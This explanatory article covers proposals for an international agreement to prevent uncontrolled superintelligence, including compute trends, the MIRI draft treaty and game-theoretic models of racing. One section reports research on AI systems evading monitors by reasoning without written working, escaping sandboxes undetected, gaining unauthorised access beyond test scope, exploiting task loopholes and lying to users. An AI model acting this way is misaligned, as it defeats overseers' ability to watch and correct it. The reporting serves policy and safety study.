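# Proposals for an agreement among the United States, China and Russia to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence

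## Superintelligence, the three powers and the forms an agreement can take

Proposals for an international agreement on superintelligence would have governments jointly limit the development of AI systems that would outperform people at nearly everything and that nobody could reliably control. The United States and China are the countries most able to build one, so the proposals usually start with them. Some add Russia, for reasons that have little to do with its AI industry. No such limits exist today. The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents at a summit in Washington in September 2026, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and neither government accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

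In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly backs it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, set out what such a prohibition might look like in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that their plan would forgo useful AI and give up the American lead, which are among the main reasons for opposing it. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, because the United States and China both treat AI as a key field of economic and military competition.

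### What the terms mean

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially more capable than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. A program that beats every chess player, or proves theorems that no mathematician could, is not superintelligent unless it also surpasses people at planning, engineering, persuasion and other cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues require superiority at all cognitive tasks, while others require it at nearly all. The difference could matter a good deal in a legal text, because under the stricter wording a developer could point to one task that people still do better and deny that the rules apply.

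Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, which makes it less capable than superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first, and they want AI development to stop before reaching it, because an AGI that could do AI research might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now.

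Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse in that no person has to want the harm. When a terrorist gets an AI to help him design a pathogen, the AI is doing what he wants, and the usual remedies of keeping it away from him, watching him and arresting him apply. Scher and colleagues describe two routes to loss of control. An AI might disempower people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that takes no account of human survival.

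The difference between misuse and loss of control matters for diplomacy. Fear of a rival's use of AI in war gives a government a reason to get the technology first. Being first helps much less against loss of control, because the system that escapes may be the government's own. The analysts in the ABC News report accepted that out-of-control AI threatens both countries in theory, though they disagreed about how likely it is. They also thought AI-aided terrorism could endanger both, so rivals have a common interest in preventing some kinds of misuse too. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since a thief who steals a model and removes its safeguards may be unable to stop it.

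### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To make one, a developer needs specialised chips to do the arithmetic, data for the model to learn from (mostly text, images and computer code) and algorithms, the mathematical procedures that govern the learning.

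These come together in a training run, the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. The weights start out random. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of fragments, for weeks or months. In later rounds, the software reinforces answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

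A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust these by hand to give the model a particular goal. Researchers can find and activate some features inside a model, but they don't understand most of how it works. Much of the worry about loss of control arises because developers must therefore learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it, and tests cannot cover every situation it will later meet.

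Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and the unit for training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a standard language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, but in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. One H100 would need more than 400 years to train this model, and 10,000 of them would need about two and a half weeks. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4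 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

People who draft rules like this number because a developer can work it out before training begins, well before anyone can test the finished model. But better algorithms or cleaner data can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks through careful selection and cleaning of its data.

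FLOP measthe computation in a training run. Analysts compare chips using H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter for running finished models. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

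### The United States, China and Russia compared

American companies make the strongest public models (the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families), and Chinese developers trail them by months. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. The commercial gap is larger. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

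The gap in hardware is also wide. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it counts by ownership and omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Against the world total of 17.1 million in the Stanford HAI report, the median would add almost four percentage points, which accounts for most of the difference between the two counts. Chinese developers can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI notes is generally permitted under American export controls. The smuggling estimate does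 not include these rented chips.

Individual data centres show the same imbalance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China cannot easily make up the shortfall at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips its share could be around 1% by 2028. One constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI puts the gap in usable supply at 73-fold in 2026. Huawei also has to use older manufacturing processes. Software is another handicap, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training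 when they can get them.

The United States is vulnerable to shocks in chip supply because one Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an agreement between states would mostly restrict machines owned by these five American companies.

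Russia is not a frontier AI power. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg) charts Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Russia shares the small remainder with every other country. Sanctions make it hard for Russia to catch up. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2026) found that export controls had considerably reduced Russia's imports of critical goods, and that China was the most important country for getting around those controls. Imports of ordinary processors have also become harder to trace. TrendForce's *Intel and AMD Imports to Russia Plunge 90%* (2025) relays Russian customs figures showing that recorded imports fell 81% from AMD and 95% from Intel in 2024, although local firms say that chips still arrive. In software, Russia is moving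 from dependence on the United States to dependence on China, as the title of The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* indicates.

Russia still matters because of its nuclear arsenal and its permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It and the United States hold most of the world's nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues list AI that undermines nuclear deterrence among the developments that could trigger a war, and a government that thought a rival's AI was about to neutralise its missiles could strike first even if it had no notable AI of its own. Russia can also veto a Security Council resolution that would make AI limits binding on all UN members or impose UN sanctions on a country that ignores them. However, an agreement could start without Russia. The governing council that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with only the United States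 and China, and could add other states later.

### The White House's "super intelligence"

Since September 2026 the US government has used almost the same word for something much broader. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that Washington would say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound unreal. A week later he signed an order replacing the older term, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Stanciuc (2026) observed in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the technology and its legal definition are unchanged. SI therefore includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, such as a service that recommends films.

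China appears to tolerate the term "super intelligence" (SI) in American documents without having adopted it. After the summit, the White House said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as SI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that China "respects" the American choice (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A Chinese-language list of the summit's outcomes still uses "artificial intelligence dialogue" and "artificial intelligence incidents" (香港中通社 [Hong Kong China News Agency], *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法*, 2026). Russia objects to the term outright, and Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov tied it to an American drive for technological dominance (Sputnik, *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

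The label confuses the debate. People could reasonably assume that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" created by two presidents is about preventing superintelligence, but its stated subject is the risks and benefits of AI in general. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in early December 2026, anyone applying the federal definition would have thought he wanted to outlaw all AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms in use on departments' websites. She also quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who expects Congress to reserve SI for frontier language models that approach or reach the high bar the word implies. That would bring the official meaning much closer to the usual one. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

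### From a joint statement to a treaty

Governments that want to cooperate on superintelligence have instruments of very different strength to choose from. In order from weak to strong:

- A joint statement records a shared aim, such as keeping AI under human control, and creates no legal duty.
- A hotline gives officials an agreed way to warn or question each other during an incident, while each country stays free to build what it likes.
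- A bilateral agreement with reporting obliges two governments to tell each other about certain activities, for example training runs above a given size, but leaves each of them largely dependent on the other's honesty.
- A binding treaty with inspections puts limits into international law and lets the parties check, at data centres and other sites, that everyone is keeping to them.

The incident channel of September 2026 is a hotline. Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. In November 2025, MIRI published the model text of a treaty with inspections.

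The stronger instruments provide more assurance but require more of the countries that sign. Inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn its owner's secrets, and Scher and colleagues count such leaks among the risks of their own plan. They accept the risk because they expect the parties to distrust one another, and a promise that nobody can check would not reassure a rival. They also include a staged version that starts from present conditions and adds obligations step by step, since they do not expect governments to move straight to a treaty.

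## Why proponents want rules before superintelligence exists

The MIRI draft agreement would restrict a technology that nobody has built. Governments rarely regulate a technology before it exists, and many safety rules for aircraft, medicines and reactors followed accidents. Proponents of an early agreement have four reasons for not waiting. These rest on different premises, so someone who doubts that AI will ever automate its own research can still accept that large data centres are easier to inspect than small ones.

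### Mistakes that nobody could correct

When an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause and manufacturers change the design. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody could do this after humans lost control of a superintelligence. They think humanity would probably survive other grave dangers from advanced AI, such as new biological weapons, wars and economic upheaval, but that a superintelligence might permanently remove people's power to recover.

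This justifies early rules only if developers might build a superintelligence before they can reliably give it acceptable goals, a superintelligence with the wrong goals could overpower the people trying to stop it, and milder failures in weaker systems would not teach developers enough to prevent the fatal one.

Scher and colleagues support the first premise by pointing to easier problems that developers had not solved by late 2025. Users could still word requests so that models gave answers their developers had tried to block, and models still exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models. The figure is an impression rather than a measurement. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit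 that campaigns for a ban.

No experiment can settle the second premise yet, because it concerns a system that does not exist. On the third, Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If problems instead grow gradually with capability, waiting and learning looks much better.

Proponents can support early rules without thinking catastrophe is likely. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and they note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Governments can lift a limit that proves unnecessary, but they could not take back control from a superintelligence. However, Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarian rule,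 which can also be hard to undo.

### Research that outpaces diplomacy

AI already does part of the work of building better AI. Once it does all of that work, each generation of models could design the next, so Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

Treaties move slowly by comparison. Under the MIRI draft, the parties would meet to review the agreement every three years, and a feedback loop that took only months could start and finish between two meetings. To allow for this, the head of the agreement's technical body could change key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days before the governing council had to approve, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the text. An official can only use such a power if governments have already created the post, and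 this is the main argument for agreeing on rules before superintelligence exists.

This argument assumes that AI can take over all research, including choosing what to try, and that a shortage of chips or slow experiments would not stall the loop. The evidence so far is mixed. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities.

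By the autumn METR was less reassuring. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to judge AI R&D acceleration from outside. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. A foreign government would see far less than METR did, and might learn of a feedback loop in AI R&D only from its results.

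Others think the loop is further off. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, since such results can go out of date within months.

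### Training that inspectors can still find

Developing frontier AI currently requires large-scale industry. Miotti points out that the Taiwanese foundry that makes most AI chips depends on machines that only one Dutch company builds, and that the data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of an AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Inspectors could therefore find most of what they would need to monitor.

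This may not last, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the need falls by a factor *r* each year, the time for a hundredfold fall is:

years = log 100 ÷ log *r*

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years. More recent estimates of the rate are mostly higher, though they vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, collects estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

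*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the pace of algorithmic progress from models' capabilities, training compute and release dates. With compute held constant, better algorithms raised capability by 0.297 units a year on the paper's scale. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) raised it by 0.168 units. The central estimate is therefore that a year of better algorithms raised capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or roughly six. For frontier models, the equivalent multiple was about nine.

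| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | Low end, *The Closing Window* | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | Frontier models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | High end, *The Closing Window* | 1.1 |

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100 chips, if each achieves 40% of its peak speed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes the same time on 1,000 chips. At the sixfold rate, the requirement would fall to 10²² FLOP after about five years, and 16 H100s could complete that run in less than three weeks. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Satellites would not be able to identify a cluster that small.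 *The Closing Window* extends the trend to the point where a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and governments could no longer control AI by controlling compute.

The calculation applies only to a capability that somebody has already reached, which proponents do not always make clear. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the first superintelligence might well come from a data centre bigger than any that exists now. Falling compute requirements help those who come later, such as a state with a small secret project, so they mainly affect how long a halt could last. Scher and colleagues think it might have to last decades.

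The rate at which compute requirements fall may also depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers extrapolated evidence that two innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more at larger scale, so a small cluster might benefit less than the averages suggest, and a cap on training runs might slow the fall in requirements. If so, the deadline is less tight than the table implies, but a limit adopted early would also stay enforceable for longer.

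### Bargaining before the winner is known

A government can accept a rule more easily before it knows whether the rule will hurt it. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this a veil of uncertainty. Suppose winning a race is worth 10 to a government, losing it is worth nothing, and a deal that restrains both sides is worth 6 to each. At even odds, racing is worth 5 on average, so both governments prefer the deal. If one of them comes to believe it has an 80% chance of winning, it values racing at 8 and rejects the deal.

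The argument requires governments to be unsure who will win and to agree about how uncertain the outcome is. If each side privately gives itself an 80% chance, both will race. The US government already seems confident. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China by Epoch AI's count, and President Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period".

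Fear of losing control of superintelligence could bring the leading country back to negotiations, since being first offers little protection against that danger. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough for rivals to negotiate, and that the instinct for self-preservation could work where formal regulation has not. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, came back from meetings with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives convinced that there was a basis for structured talks on loss of control. However, they had gone there to make the case for such talks, and informal conversations do not commit a government. Their hopes, like Greminger's, rest on shared fear rather than uncertainty about who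 will win, so they do not depend on acting before a leader emerges. The argument for acting before then seems the weakest of the four, since the United States and China are already far from even.

### Evidence on whether developers are in control now

The case for early rules would be weaker if developers could show that they control their current models. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend, had been low in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report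 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. If the reviewers are right, the reassurance will not last long, because developers are working hard to remove the limits on capability that it depends on.

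Developers commonly have a second AI watch an agent for misbehavior by reading its actions, its written reasoning, or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) relays the finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss whatever the model works out without writing down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep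 this up over tens of thousands of words.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes refusals, and the model refused in 64% of its test rounds. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all rounds there. The tests used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The experiments show what models can do when instructed, but they did not measure how often models try it unprompted.

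Some failures happened outside simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search missed one case, from January 2026, which it found only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In a separate incident at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people beyond their assigned task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest hacking tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by October.

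People could still stop the systems in all these cases, so none was a loss of control in the sense that matters for an agreement. But a seven-month gap before anyone noticed is a poor sign for oversight of more capable models. Models may also be becoming both safer and harder to monitor, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggested when GPT-6 Astra came out. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) doubts that anyone can yet tell. She points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment tests.

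### What experts estimate, and how much the estimates are worth

Without such measurements, both sides often rely on expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, assuming that someone builds AI able to outperform people at all tasks. The research group AI Impacts, which ran the survey, contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) replied.

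The median answer to that question was only 5%, so the same data can support a more or a less alarming headline. The median rose to 10% when the survey asked about extinction or similar disempowerment through a failure to control AI. The low response rate could have biased the results if worried researchers were more willing to reply, and people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. The survey is also three years old and predates all the models tested above.

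Specialist forecasters have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, has given a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei has given 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. These are answers to different questions, and neither outcome necessarily means extinction, so the estimates cannot be averaged. They show that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, but a government cannot use them to determine whether the risk is 1% or 20%, and some of the arguments below depend on the difference.

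### Objections to acting early

Critics can fairly ask what a treaty would prohibit, since no superintelligence exists to examine and inspectors cannot measure whether a system is "better than people at all cognitive tasks." A vague ban might cover nothing, or most of the software industry. Proponents answer that governments can regulate the ingredients. The MIRI draft regulates training compute, clusters of chips and certain kinds of research, and a technical body could update the definitions. Inspectors could check compliance with these rules, but the numerical limits are partly guesswork. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set the ceiling low, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and accept a great deal of over-regulation in exchange for a margin of safety. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that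 much compute, and none was a superintelligence.

Critics object that early rules lock in bad ideas and give up real benefits. Diplomats might build a treaty around compute just before it stops mattering, and patients might die of diseases that a more capable AI would have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues at MIRI respond that people could keep using existing AI, that the technical body could authorise specialised training runs for purposes such as medicine, and that the parties could amend the agreement. These measures would not provide the benefits of general systems more capable than today's, and the researchers do not claim otherwise.

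The disagreement depends partly on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, as a rough calculation shows. If superintelligence would halve the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a 20-year halt would mean 600 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so a halt that removed the whole risk would save more lives than it lost. At 5%, the figure is 400 million, which is fewer than the 600 million lost to the halt. Counting future generations greatly strengthens the case for a halt, while doubting that a halt would remove much of the risk weakens it.

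A halt might make the arrival of superintelligence more abrupt, because factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas until the agreement ended or somebody broke it and used everything at once. Epoch AI found that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and algorithms may be becoming six times as efficient each year. If both trends continued for three years, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could train with the equivalent of about 3,800 times as much compute as before.

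The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by limiting training and restricting research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. It also lets the other parties act to ensure that a country that withdraws does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. But ordinary chip production could continue under monitoring, so hardware would still accumulate in known places. The draft's answer to the objection therefore depends on its limits on research, and ideas are much harder to monitor than data centres. An agreement that only capped training runs would not answer the objection at all.

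Political realists doubt that these arguments will matter before a catastrophe, because governments seldom accept burdensome limits because of a forecast. Events in 2026 partly support their view. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because of its hacking abilities, and Miotti reports that the head of the National Security Agency confirmed the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews before release and, later, export controls, but did not seek international limits on development.

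MIRI argues that many policies gain political support suddenly, after a near miss, a surge of public concern or a change of mind among policymakers, and that officials will then need a text they can use. This is a good reason to prepare a draft, but not to expect anyone to sign it soon. Proponents are also betting that a limited disaster would come before an irreversible one and so serve as a warning. Kelly and colleagues would rather not rely on a disaster. In China, they presented a method for tracking early warning signs of loss of control, adapted from the practice of intelligence services.

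Kapoor and colleagues dispute the whole case's underlying assumption about how AI brings change. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative, but they think the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change. A better drug candidate, for example, still has to go through clinical trials. They observe that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles, and therefore focus on slowing capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which argues against treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want society to invest in resilience to misuse and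 accidents, whoever builds the models.

Proponents can reply that these obstacles slow the adoption of AI much more than they slow an AI acting without permission. A hospital takes years to approve a new system, but the Claude models in Anthropic's tests got into other organisations' computers without approval from anyone there. Better-defended computers would have made that harder, which supports the case for resilience. The two sides disagree mainly about whether any defence would hold against a system that outperforms its defenders at nearly everything, and evidence from today's models cannot settle the question. Their positions still overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and MIRI wants to use the time gained from a halt partly to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

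## Why rival states race and when restraint pays

A government can believe superintelligence is dangerous and still try to build it first, because holding back achieves little if a rival carries on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that reasoning holds.

### A game with two governments

Suppose two governments each choose between restraint and racing. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets only 1, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. A government that races alone gets 4, and its restrained rival gets 0. One government's payoffs look like this, and the other's are the mirror image:

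| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A government does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI companies.

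Suppose any race, by one government or both, has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe worth −10 to each. A lone racer then gets 4 if there is no catastrophe and −10 if there is, for an average payoff of 4 − 14*p*.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −10*p* |
| Race | 4 − 14*p* | 1 − 11*p* |

If its rival is keeping its word, a government does better to show restraint than to cheat when 3 exceeds 4 − 14*p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. But if the rival is already racing, the government does better to race too at any *p* below 100%, because the rival's project creates the danger anyway. At a *p* of 10%, each government gets 3 if both show restraint and −0.1 if both race, but a government that stops while the other races gets −1.

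Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the governments end up in depends on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, restraint pays only if a government's confidence that its rival will also restrain is above:

confidence needed = (1 − *p*) ÷ 13*p*

The confidence required is 69% when *p* is 10% and 31% when *p* is 20%. When *p* is 5%, no amount of confidence is enough. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, similarly argues, without the algebra, that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. She thinks verification can supply that confidence without trust, provided it makes cheating risky and expensive enough.

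A government has less reason to join a race if two racers are more dangerous than one, for instance because competition makes both take fewer precautions. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% when only one state races. A government facing a rival that will race regardless would then do better to hold back if joining in would raise the chance above about 18%.

### Disagreement, decisive leads and third parties

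The 7% threshold depends on the payoffs, and nobody knows the true payoffs. If the catastrophe is scored at −100, which seems more fitting for human extinction, the threshold falls to about 1%. If the lone racer wins lasting dominance worth 8 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 28%. A government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive therefore needs far more convincing evidence of danger before it will hold back.

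The two sides may also disagree about *p*. A government that puts it at 2% will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20% will then race too, since it expects −1.2 from racing and −2 from holding back. One government's fear is therefore not enough to prevent a race. A penalty for cheating could still lead the less worried government to hold back, even if it never accepted the danger. At 2%, it expects to gain only 0.72 by cheating on a restrained rival, so a larger expected penalty would deter it.

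Wagman suggests another way around the disagreement. The governments would agree in advance on which warning signs should trigger a pause, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. A government that thinks the signs will never appear gives up little by agreeing.

If the United States and China both show restraint while a third country races, each of them gets −10*p*, the same as a government that stops alone. They would need to be able to stop the third country or be sure that it was too far behind to matter.

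### More racers and more information

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013, models how much care competing teams take. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest capability after subtracting its precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster that ruins everyone.

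In a simple version of the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and its level of precaution ranges from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each sets its level of precaution at 1 divided by the number of teams. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

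Surprisingly, the danger grows when the teams learn how capable they all are. The leader then takes precautions only as large as its lead, because anything more would tempt the runner-up to cut corners and overtake it. The average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, which raises the chance of disaster to 67% and 83%, respectively. Reducing hostility can also eliminate the risk. If two teams that knew nothing about capabilities each valued the other's safe victory half as much as its own, both would adopt full precautions.

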